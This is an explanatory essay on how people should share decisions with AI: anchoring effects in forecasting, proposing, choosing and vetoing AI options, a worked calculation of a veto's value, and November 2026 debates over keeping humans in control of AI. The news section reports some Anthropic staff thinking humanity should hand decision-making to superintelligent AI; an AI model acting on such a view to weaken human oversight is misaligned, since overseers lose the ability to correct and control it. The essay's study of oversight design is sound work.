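Looking at the AI's estimate makes each person more accurate, so each has good reason to do it. But every answer then includes half of the AI's error, which averaging cannot remove. If someone instead collected the 25 estimates before people saw the AI's, then combined their average with the AI's estimate using the best weights, the typical error would be about 0.74 months.

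In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 pooled analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The negative average therefore mostly reflects that arrangement and is much weaker evidence about people who give their views first. The venture study did collect independent judgements and still found no gain, so independence is not enough when the person has little to add.

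How people use the AI probably matters too. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted the members of 14 small forecasting teams into "automators", who mostly adopted the model's answer, "validators", who used it to check their own guess, and "cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with it. An automator satisfies a rule that a human must make the decision, but adds almost no independent judgement. The study sorted people after the fact, so it can't show that changing someone's style would improve their forecasts.

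### Proposing, choosing and vetoing

To widen the search, people should propose options before they see the AI's. A staff could write down three responses to a crisis, have the AI write its own, and then compare them all. Bad proposals do little harm as long as whoever compares them can recognise them as bad. That is hard to ensure in strategy, because there is no quick way to score proposals and the people who wrote them may also be judging them.

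A person who only chooses among an AI's options cannot add one that the AI missed. They can still improve the result if they know something about the aims, such as which losses the public would accept. Evidence from decision tasks suggests that a person without such knowledge will often pick a worse option than a strong AI's first choice.

A veto narrows the search. Its value lies in stopping rare disasters, and it depends on what the mistakes and the delay cost. Suppose 5% of an AI's plans contain a serious mistake that would cost 100 units. A reviewer stops 60% of those plans, but also stops 10% of the sound ones, at a cost of 5 units each. The average gain per plan is

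0.05 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 ≈ 2.5 units.

The review is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than the gain from the review. If a mistake would do only 10 units of harm, the same reviewer does net harm even with no delay. If the AI improves until 1% of its plans contain a 100-unit mistake, the gain falls to about 0.1 units, so almost any delay outweighs it. By this reasoning, people should keep a veto over decisions such as launching an attack long after they have stopped approving routine ones.

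Delay is sometimes useful in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that leaders may need to slow things down so that tempers can cool. Missile defence systems have no time for this, but a government deciding whether to retaliate often does. If both sides' AI systems could respond within seconds, requiring human review might protect each side from the other's mistakes as well as its own.

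### Human control in November 2026

Political and business leaders argued about these roles in November 2026, mostly without mentioning diversity. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its story.

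The experiments give some support for handing decisions over to AI. Where AI is clearly the better judge, giving a person the final say has usually made results worse, and in medicine or defence worse results can kill people. But the experiments measured success against a goal the researchers had set, so they don't show who should set a country's goals, or whether people would accept decisions they had no power to reverse.

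Amodei made a similar distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Strategic decisions are hard to classify this way because one plan can involve both. Planning a supply route is a task, but deciding how many casualties to risk for a faster route is a question of government.

Governments have been less specific. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both statements make people responsible, which is a sound aim whether or not human input diversifies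 AI search. But "involved" could describe an officer with a week to prepare alternatives or one with 30 seconds to cancel a strike, because neither statement specifies whether people should draft the options, choose between them or hold a veto.
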